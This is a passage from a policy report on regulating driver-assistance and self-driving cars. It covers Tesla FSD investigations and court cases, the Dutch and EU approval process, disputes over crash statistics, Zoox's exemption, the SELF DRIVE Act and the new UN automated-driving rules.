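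The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began work on better warning software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, a step that can lead to a recall.

That July the agency wrote to Tesla that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In the same letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency also asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021, and radar can detect a vehicle through fog that a camera can't see through.

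*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a later crash in New Jersey that killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, and reports that Tesla's data confirm its driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases from federal records. Redactions in those records make it hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

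The software is not always at fault when a Tesla crashes. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Courts and the product's name

Tesla has argued in court that the driver is responsible, as its manuals say. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami only partly agreed. The case arose from the 2019 crash in which a Tesla ran a stop sign while the driver, with a foot on the accelerator, reached for a dropped phone. Tesla insisted for years that it lacked key data from the crash. The jury set total damages at $329 million and put a third of the blame on Tesla, so the company owed about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused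 to overturn the verdict.

In September 2025, shortly before trial, Tesla settled a case over a 15-year-old boy killed in California in 2019. Settlements like this spare families a long court case, but they keep the evidence out of open court.

Critics say the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" encourage people to stop watching the road. California's DMV brought a case against Tesla over the names in 2022. In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's ruling that Tesla's use of them broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to comply. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

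It is hard to measure how many crashes a name causes, but calling a system that needs constant supervision "full self-driving" did little for safety. NHTSA reached a similar view of "Autopilot". In Europe, where Tesla needed approval, it renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving within months of regulators' complaints, while California took more than three years to get a smaller change.

### What the Netherlands approved

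On 10 April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to approve FSD. Its vehicle authority, RDW, stresses that a car with the system "is not self-driving". The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over at once. If the driver keeps looking away, the car gives a series of warnings and eventually disables the system temporarily.

RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe, comparing them with data from recent Teslas driven without it. RDW's specialists checked how Tesla had collected and analysed these data.

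No American authority examined FSD nearly this thoroughly before its release. But 1.8 million kilometres is only 1.1 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it was no worse than American drivers. RDW's tests covered too little distance to establish a crash rate, though they could find obvious faults.

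By about June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) "without any relevant incidents". At the human crash rate in the Insurance Institute's study, they would have had around 60 police-reportable crashes. American city streets are an imperfect guide to Dutch roads, but zero crashes would be astonishing, since other drivers would surely have run into some of the Teslas. RDW probably counts only some crashes as "relevant", but it does not define the term. It also softened its conclusion, first calling FSD safer than other driver assistance systems and later "at least as safe".

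### Objections in Europe

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues against the approval in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). It says that drivers will supervise FSD badly, and that Europe should not adopt a system that American investigators are still examining. Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes once the system is in use.

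RDW answers that European cars run different software, so the American version is not comparable. That is a fair reply to the red-light cases, but less so to the worry about inattention, because European drivers also get bored. And if the versions are not comparable, Tesla's huge American mileage is little evidence of safety in Europe.

In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC told transport ministers that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a safety benefit. It added that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance features European law already requires. RDW says commercial secrecy limits what it can publish, and Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. RDW may have good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

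There are also doubts about the authority's independence. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The emails do not prove that Tesla succeeded, since RDW approved the system only after a long examination.

A setting that let drivers have FSD exceed the speed limit it detected by as much as 50% drew particular criticism. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed this setting, according to GoAuto (2026). Just Auto reported that Finland's transport agency also had concerns about overtaking on winding roads and driving fast on slippery ones.

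### The vote on 15 December

RDW granted its approval under an exemption for technology that does not fit existing European rules. Other member states may recognise the approval, and twelve countries had approved FSD nationally by late November. For the approval to apply throughout the European Union, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, must vote for it in committee. The committee discussed FSD at two meetings without voting, and may vote on 15 December 2026.

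Tesla has made concessions to win approval. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, a change RDW approved in November, and this setting returns to zero whenever the car starts. The car also warns inattentive drivers sooner, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres per hour. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the European Commission has written that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before approval.

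Germany's transport minister backed approval in October. France, one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The result could still be close. The twelve countries contain about 28.7% of the population (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026), and France and Germany would raise that to roughly 62%. If all fourteen voted yes, Tesla would still need at least one more country and a few more percentage points of the population.

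A rejection would also end the national approvals after six months. Approval would affect more than Tesla, because the Commission would then have to seek changes to the United Nations (UN) regulation on driver assistance. ETSC objects that the committee would be settling a major policy question in private. Britain and Japan have asked for work on the UN regulation to pause until countries have more experience with the systems already allowed.

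### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla mainly argues that a person using FSD is safer than a person driving without it. In November 2025 it claimed that North American cars using FSD had about one major collision every 5 million miles, compared with one every 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. That would be a sevenfold improvement. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so FSD switching off at the last moment doesn't improve its record.

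The comparison has several serious flaws, however. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking whether or not FSD is on. Their owners also choose when to use the system. Suppose cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on easy roads and twice on difficult ones, whether a person or FSD is driving. People who drive equally on both will have 1.1 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the miles they drive with FSD are on easy roads, its rate will be 0.38. FSD would look almost three times as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

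Tesla may also be missing some crashes. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period it studied. In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a proper crash rate. In interviews with Reuters, a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine people who had labelled driving data for the company also raised doubts about the system's safety.

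RDW's comparison with similar Teslas driven without FSD is a better design because it removes the advantage of a newer car. If Tesla published such figures for matching roads and weather, independent researchers could check whether FSD helps. It may well help, but the present figures cannot settle whether it does, and they measure the software and its human supervisor together.

### The robotaxi service

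That last limitation matters most for Tesla's robotaxis, which are supposed to drive without the supervisor. The service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides there without that employee. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless testing, its service launched in 2025 with a person in the driver's seat. Very similar cars could therefore count as self-driving in Texas and as driver assistance in California.

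On 3 September 2026, Tesla added a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. In October, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. It put the number of these robotaxis, including Cybercabs, at about 1,000. The petitioner supplied three videos and reported no crashes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) states only that the agency will decide whether to investigate.

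Like Waymo, Tesla must report its robotaxis' crashes to NHTSA, but it has not published the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Miles with an employee on board would need a separate total, because the employee may have prevented some crashes.

Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. It would not take long to find out. If 500 of them each drove 100 miles a day unsupervised, they would cover 5 million miles in 100 days. At the rate the Insurance Institute found in Austin, human drivers would have about 17 reportable crashes over that distance. If Tesla's cars had six or fewer, that would be good evidence that they were safer on those streets, while 30 would be good evidence that they were not.

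## American federal rules and the fight over self-certification

No federal rule requires Tesla to publish its robotaxis' driverless mileage, and none sets a standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA has considered the subject since 2016 and now hopes to finish a first standard by January 2029. A bill in Congress would require all manufacturers to write a safety case but let each one decide whether its own cars are ready.

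### Years of voluntary guidance

In a September 2016 policy, the Obama administration asked developers to send NHTSA an assessment covering 15 safety topics. It also raised the possibility of Congress letting the agency approve self-driving cars before they went on sale. A year later, the Trump administration replaced this policy with guidance on 12 topics and told companies they did not need to wait for NHTSA before deploying.

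Congress tried to legislate at about the same time. In September 2017, the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the annual limit on exempted vehicles in stages from 2,500 to 100,000. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, but several Democrats thought its safety provisions were too weak, and the full Senate never voted on it.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked the public how the agency might objectively define and assess the safety of an automated driving system (ADS), but no standard followed. In January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the agency proposed a voluntary review programme, AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases, according to a summary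 by NTEA (2025), a trade association for the work-truck industry. NHTSA would have used the assessments to set conditions for each participant, and participants would have had to report regularly.

AV STEP lapsed under the next administration. It was the closest the agency had come to the independent review that safety groups want, although a company with weak evidence could have chosen not to take part.

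### Removing the driver from the standards

On 24 April 2025, NHTSA and its parent, the Department of Transportation, announced the current framework for automated vehicles. One of its main aims is to rewrite equipment standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA has proposed changes to its rules on gear selection, windscreens, tyre labels and brakes, and plans others on mirrors, lights, controls and stability control.

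In June 2026, NHTSA proposed a rule that would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency would keep its performance requirements and remove only the parts that restrict design, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

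It is sensible not to require a brake pedal in a car that has no driver to press it, because the pedal wouldn't make the car safer. But the agency's existing brake tests depend on a person pressing one. An engineer could send the braking command electronically, but would probably need an interface supplied by the manufacturer. The National Law Review lists testing brakes without a pedal among the unresolved questions, along with how to use forward-facing crash-test dummies in seats that face other directions.

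### Zoox's exemption

Zoox first tried to put its robotaxi on the road by self-certifying that it met every applicable federal standard, although the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and its passengers sit facing each other. NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim in 2023. On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company remove or cover all statements that the vehicle complied, and then closed the investigation. The dispute took about two years to resolve, even though it concerned equipment, which is much easier to check than driving.

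Zoox also wanted to charge for rides. NHTSA invited comments on its application in March 2026 and approved a commercial exemption on 29 July, the first for a robotaxi without manual controls. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). By the terms of the grant and Carrier Management's account of it:

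- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public.
- It must report crashes, inappropriate stops on the road and other problems in more detail than an ordinary manufacturer.
- All its remote operators must work in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the cars operate.
- NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures, and can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

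State and local rules still apply. Zoox can now charge passengers in Las Vegas, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

The exemption's legal basis was that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Morrison was confident about the equipment but said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving worked properly. That same month, Zoox had recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke at an emergency, which was a good reason for caution.

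The authorizations give NHTSA something close to the staged permission that safety groups have proposed. But they apply only because Zoox left out equipment that the standards require. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so its fleet, which is roughly 40 times as large as Zoox's, operates without these federal conditions.

The exemption limit also affects how quickly a company can grow. At 2,500 cars a year, Waymo would need eight years to deploy its planned 20,000 cars if they had no manual controls and needed exemptions. NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to use, and under a rule announced in July 2026, they can cover vehicles that a company built before its exemption took effect. The agency is considering an application from Robomart, which makes a low-speed driverless vehicle.

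NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that exemptions for individual vehicles may become unnecessary once the new equipment standards are complete. If so, NHTSA would lose the opportunity to attach conditions to those exemptions. A company like Zoox could then certify its own vehicle and deploy it without federal review of how it drives, unless the agency had finished a driving standard first.

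### What a federal driving test would need

NHTSA's planned driving standard (RIN 2127-AM99) would identify "behavioral competencies" and set tests to measure them. A competency is something a car must be able to do, such as yield to an ambulance. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles pass.

American law requires safety standards to be objective. In 1972 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by Chrysler, that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions. The result must come from instruments rather than an examiner's opinion. The ordinary driving test would fail this requirement because examiners use their judgement.

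If NHTSA wrote a test in which a car approaches a school bus with flashing red lights, it would have to specify the positions of the bus and any dummy children, the car's speed, the light and the weather. It would also need a measurable standard for passing, such as stopping at least 20 feet away and waiting until the red lights go off. The waiting requirement matters because some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses in 2025 and then drove on too early. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed that fault.

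The number of runs matters too. If a car behaves correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so its manufacturer could not be certain it would pass. A car that makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of 20 would have a 60% chance of passing all ten. More runs would distinguish the two cars more reliably, but would cost more and would still test only one situation.

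Even finding a place to run the test could be a problem. A robotaxi designed to drive only in mapped parts of a city might not drive on NHTSA's test track because the track is outside its operational design domain. The company could map the track, but it would then know the test location in advance. Varying the test conditions, as Owens suggests, would reduce that advantage.

A standard like this would be useful as a minimum. It could catch a car that never recognises a stopped school bus or drives into a clearly marked construction zone. But it could not show that a car was safer than a human driver, for the statistical reasons Kalra and Paddock gave.

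In September 2026, NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step that mainly asks for information, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). It would then normally publish a proposal, consider comments and write the final rule. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves about two years. To help, NHTSA is backing a three-year, $5 million research consortium run by an affiliate of SAE. If the consortium takes the full three years from its announcement in July 2026, it will finish about six months after Trump's term ends.

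The agency may manage this by starting with a few simple tests. But it first asked for comments on a similar idea six years ago, and Owens expects a full set of standards to take about a decade.

### What is binding now

On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that runs to 2030. It brings these plans together but creates no new obligations. The strategy commits the department to seek recognition abroad for American self-certification, while NHTSA takes part in work on United Nations rules.

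| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on how a car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards | Binding | None; they cover equipment and design |
| NHTSA's power over defects | Binding | Can force a recall for dangerous driving |
| Standing General Order | Binding | Requires crash reports but sets no standard |
| Conditions on Zoox's exemption | Binding on Zoox until July 2028 | Let NHTSA control deployment in stages |
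| Guidance of 2017 | Voluntary | Lists topics for companies to consider |
| National strategy | Not binding | Describes future plans |
| Standard on driving competencies | In preparation | Would set tests of driving |

NHTSA is also updating the 2017 guidance to cover remote assistance, software updates, emergency scenes and safety management systems. The guidance will still be voluntary. In a July letter to Congress, quoted by Fischer, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for compulsory safety management systems, an end to "restrictive deployment caps" and a pilot programme that could override state laws.

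### The SELF DRIVE Act

The leading U.S. House bill on driverless cars is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on 5 February. It would apply to systems at Level 3 and above, so it would not cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Under the bill as introduced, a manufacturer could not sell or deploy a car with an ADS unless it had developed a safety case. The document would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system posed no unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the analysis of hazards and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge performance. It would also explain how the car met a list of competencies, including these:

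- recognising the limits of its domain and responding when it reaches them;
- detecting pedestrians, cyclists, emergency workers and school buses;
- obeying traffic law;
- reaching a minimal risk condition when necessary, for Level 4 and 5 systems.

The bill would give NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the software, but it does not define a version. Companies would have to revise their safety cases constantly if every update counted, while a small change with serious effects might not be covered if only major releases did.

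The manufacturer would write the safety case and certify that it was complete. NHTSA could ask to see it, but the bill doesn't require the agency to read or approve it before the car goes into service. The bill also doesn't require an independent assessor, although UL 4600, the industry's standard for safety cases, does.

The bill would keep the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year but make it matter much less. Manufacturers would no longer need an exemption to build a driverless car without a steering wheel, pedals or other controls meant only for a human driver, as long as passengers could order a safe stop and then get out. A separate bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, originally included reforms to the general exemption process that the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) called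 significant.

### Would the safety case change anything?

Today a manufacturer certifies that its car meets the equipment standards, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a problem. The SELF DRIVE Act would also require the manufacturer to explain in writing why the car drives safely, in a document called a safety case. NHTSA could penalise a company if its safety case were missing or incomplete, without first proving that its cars had a defect. Having to write the argument down sometimes leads engineers to find mistakes. The document could also be used as evidence in court, since the bill preserves ordinary liability claims.

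School buses are on the bill's list, so Waymo would have had to explain in its safety case how its software handled them. But the company believed that its first fix for the school bus problem had worked, and it would presumably have said so. The document would not have prevented the later violations, though it could have helped NHTSA if the agency had asked for it early and compared Waymo's claims with the videos from Austin.

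A safety case would have helped even less with Cruise, because it describes how a company expects its cars to behave, and Cruise's worst failure was not disclosing what one of its cars had done. Prosecutors could at least use a false safety case as additional evidence, though Cruise paid penalties for false reports under existing law.

The bill's data rules would probably matter more. Manufacturers would have to report their total automated mileage every quarter for five years, which would finally let outsiders estimate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. The totals would be much less useful than the figures Teoh and colleagues want, because the bill doesn't require a breakdown by city or by whether a human was supervising.

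Crash reports could also arrive later than regulators need them. Under the bill, federal crash-reporting rules for an ADS would replace the Standing General Order and give companies at least 30 days to report a crash. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash in San Francisco, so under this deadline the company's first federal report might have arrived after the suspension.

The bill would leave self-certification in place, so the manufacturer would choose the criteria, judge the evidence and decide when the car is ready to launch. Congress could change that without adopting full type approval. For example, it could require the company to file its safety case before launch with a report from an independent assessor, much as AV STEP would have required of companies that volunteered. NHTSA would then have an outside opinion even if it lacked the staff to examine every case itself.

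### The limits on state law

The bill would stop a state from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale of an automated driving system or its introduction into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, insurance, safety inspections and congestion. They could require crash reports only under rules identical to the federal ones, but could obtain federal crash data, subject to confidentiality rules.

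It isn't clear whether California's permits would survive. The DMV could argue that a permit regulates the use of public roads and leaves a company free to sell its cars. A company could reply that a robotaxi that may not carry passengers is effectively prohibited, at least in part. Courts would probably have to decide. Their ruling would determine whether the state could again take a company's cars off the freeways, as it did with Waymo in November 2026 while NHTSA was still relying on recalls.

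Developers reasonably object to satisfying different rules in every state. However, the bill would limit state powers as soon as a company had written a safety case, even if no official had read it. The argument for a single national system would be stronger if the national regulator had to check something first.

State powers could shrink even if Congress does nothing. Because federal safety standards override differing state ones, a NHTSA standard on driving competencies could displace some state requirements on how the cars drive. The national strategy says the division between federal and state powers will stay the same, but NHTSA also says it wants one national standard to end the "patchwork" of state rules.

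### A divided vote on cars, and agreement on trucks

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Its supporters argue that it would create a consistent national framework, keep the United States ahead in the industry and require manufacturers to produce evidence of safety. Farrah, speaking for the industry, had asked for such a national safety-case requirement. Critics such as Brooks want independent review and binding minimum standards instead.

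The full committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill by June. On 21 May it had approved a different bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). But by then the Act contained no major provisions on self-driving cars, as Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) note in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

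Driverless trucks have done better in Congress. On 22 May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill on roads and public transport that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case showing that a driverless truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver.

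The truck framework is stricter than the SELF DRIVE Act in several ways. Its standard, "at least as safe as a human-driven truck", is clearer than the Act's "no unreasonable risk", but would still be hard to demonstrate before launch. A human would have to be on board any truck carrying hazardous materials that require warning signs, and any vehicle that mainly carried children. Remote drivers would have to hold the proper licence, work in the United States and follow the usual limits on driving hours. A committee that included unions, police and safety advocates would recommend further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker could be responsible for.

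These conditions probably made the framework easier for both parties to accept. They also show that Congress can regulate remote assistance if it chooses, although the SELF DRIVE Act as introduced sets no rules for the staff who support robotaxis. But safety advocates complain that the truck provisions would speed the deployment of untested vehicles, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

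### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Republican leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final transportation bill, which Congress needs to fund roads. But the House vote expected in June or July did not happen. Sharing responsibility for the bill among several committees slowed the drafting in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Congress missed its 30 September deadline and extended the existing programmes to 11 December, as Obando (2026) reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*.

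The Republicans then lost both chambers in the November elections. Many of them wanted to pass their remaining priorities before January, but poor attendance left them without a working majority in the House for a week that month, according to *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take office on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

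The truck framework has a good chance of returning. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee, has said he won't start the transportation bill over. The SELF DRIVE Act belongs to a different committee, and its prospects are worse. It passed its subcommittee by a single vote when Republicans were in charge, and will now need Democratic support to get that far again.

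## Approval under United Nations, European, British and Asian rules

American regulators are still preparing to write their first self-driving standard, but many countries that approve cars before sale have had a binding one since January 2021. At first it covered only slow motorway traffic. In June 2026 the United Nations vehicle forum adopted much broader rules, which apply to driverless taxis, buses and lorries and rely mainly on the manufacturer's argument that its system is safe.

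### Regulation 157 and its model driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that drives the car on a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour (37 mph), on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour (81 mph) and added lane changes. When the system cannot continue, it normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, then stops the car if nobody does.

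The regulation requires a car to avoid only those crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help authorities decide which crashes are preventable, an annex describes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Engineers simulate a dangerous situation with one of the models controlling the car. If the simulated car avoids the crash, the automated system should too.

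Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how the simpler model reacts when another car cuts in:

1. It notices the other car once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and reaches full braking (7.6 metres per second squared) after 0.6 seconds.

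Suppose the model is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and the other car at 70. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres while the model reacts and by another 7 metres before the two speeds match, so the model needs a gap of about 16.5 metres to avoid a crash. If the other car starts to cut in 20 metres ahead, the automated car should avoid a crash. If it starts 12 metres ahead, even the model would crash, so the automated car would only have to reduce the severity of the crash.

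This standard is unusually precise, but the models may not drive like competent and careful people. Olleja and colleagues took 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed each one without the driver's braking and let the models respond instead. The simpler model generally braked later than the people had, and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

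An authority that relied on the slower model could excuse a crash that an attentive person would have avoided. The study is small and covers only cut-ins, but these are among the simpler conflicts an automated car will face.

### What became of Mercedes-Benz's system

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021. The driver could watch a film while the system was on, and Mercedes-Benz took responsibility for crashes. It worked only in slow traffic on mapped motorways, by day and in good weather. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

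Mercedes-Benz later raised the top speed to 95 kilometres per hour, but only in Germany, Carscoops reported. In January 2026 it launched a new version of its S-Class saloon without Drive Pilot. The replacement system also works on city streets but is only Level 2. The company told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered American regulation and the value to customers, and that it was developing a faster Level 3 system. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production models some time after 2030.

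BMW also plans to drop Level 3 from its 7 Series, and Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 system before it went on sale, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

The original speed limit was partly to blame, because it confined the system to traffic jams. But Regulation 157 has allowed 130 kilometres per hour since January 2023, and Drive Pilot never went faster than 95. Cost was probably a bigger obstacle by then. A Level 3 car needs backup steering, brakes and power, and its manufacturer takes on legal risk that stays with the driver in a Level 2 car.

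This gives carmakers a reason to sell more capable driver assistance instead. In its *Briefing* on the Geneva talks, the European Transport Safety Council asked why regulators were writing rules for automated systems while also expanding assisted systems that behave like automated ones but need constant supervision. This is a good question because people are bad at supervising such systems.

### The two instruments of June 2026

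On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two almost identical sets of technical requirements, one for each of the two treaties its members belong to. Some members, including the European Union and Japan, belong to both.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | Countries with type approval, such as EU members, Japan and Britain | Countries outside the 1958 Agreement, such as the United States, Canada and China |
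| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country puts it into national law |
| Approval accepted abroad | Yes, by other countries that apply it | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Due to take effect about 30 January 2027 | Adopted; national decisions still to come |

Early reports disagreed about when Regulation 185 would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected this to happen in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the 1958 Agreement's 62 parties object. That would take 13 objections, which is very unlikely. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties took part in the vote, which was unanimous. Even if the regulation takes effect,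 any country can decide not to apply it.

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process to incorporate some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it concludes it cannot. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though the text may influence American guidance.

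The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they could apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is still making similar changes, a few standards at a time.

### What a manufacturer must show

Both instruments cover Level 3 systems and above. A manufacturer defines the system's operational design domain and then has to provide five things:

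1. **An audited safety management system.** It must cover development, production and use on the road, including how the company finds and corrects risks after launch.
2. **Credible tests.** The company must combine simulation, track tests and real driving, and show that its simulations are reliable enough for the conclusions it draws. Authorities may demand demonstrations or further tests.
3. **A safety case.** The company must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Under Regulation 185 an approval authority reviews the argument before sale. Countries using the other instrument choose their own assessor.
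4. **Data recording.** The car must store safety-related data, protect them from tampering and make them retrievable in a standard format.
5. **Monitoring after release.** The company must monitor its cars, report serious events quickly and send authorities periodic reports on broader trends.

The text also sets driving requirements, few of them numerical. The system must not cause a collision and must obey traffic law. After a crash it should stay where it is unless someone such as a police officer tells it to move. Cruise's car broke that principle in San Francisco when it pulled over with a woman underneath it.

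The audit might have helped in Waymo's school-bus case. An auditor could have asked how the company checked that its August 2025 update had not made the cars worse at something they already did well. The auditor might still have missed the fault, but could have found a weak testing process without thinking of school buses.

### Why the drafters relied on argument

Regulation 157 needed two driver models to cover three kinds of motorway conflict: a car cutting in, a car moving aside to reveal something slower, and a car braking ahead. A robotaxi in a city must also handle ambulances, roadworks and people directing traffic by hand, and no authority could write a fixed test for every combination of these. The European Union's 2022 rules cite the complexity of automated driving systems as a similar reason for examining documents as well as test results (EUR-Lex).

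The drafters found even basic definitions difficult, including that of a road user. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed that the rules treat animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the question.

They also wanted a text that both type-approval and self-certifying countries could use. A type-approval authority can examine a safety case before sale, while a self-certifying country could require one and check it later.

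Carmakers and consumer groups both object that the central standard is hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, told NHTSA that nobody can currently quantify a competent and careful driver. It also complained that a ban on causing collisions cannot be met, and that some simulation rules extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It argued that "process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor" and that outside reviewers would only add their own subjective judgement. It still supported the regulation's adoption.

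Consumer Reports is more supportive of outside review. It warned NHTSA that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It also wanted companies to report miles driven and any use of remote assistance.

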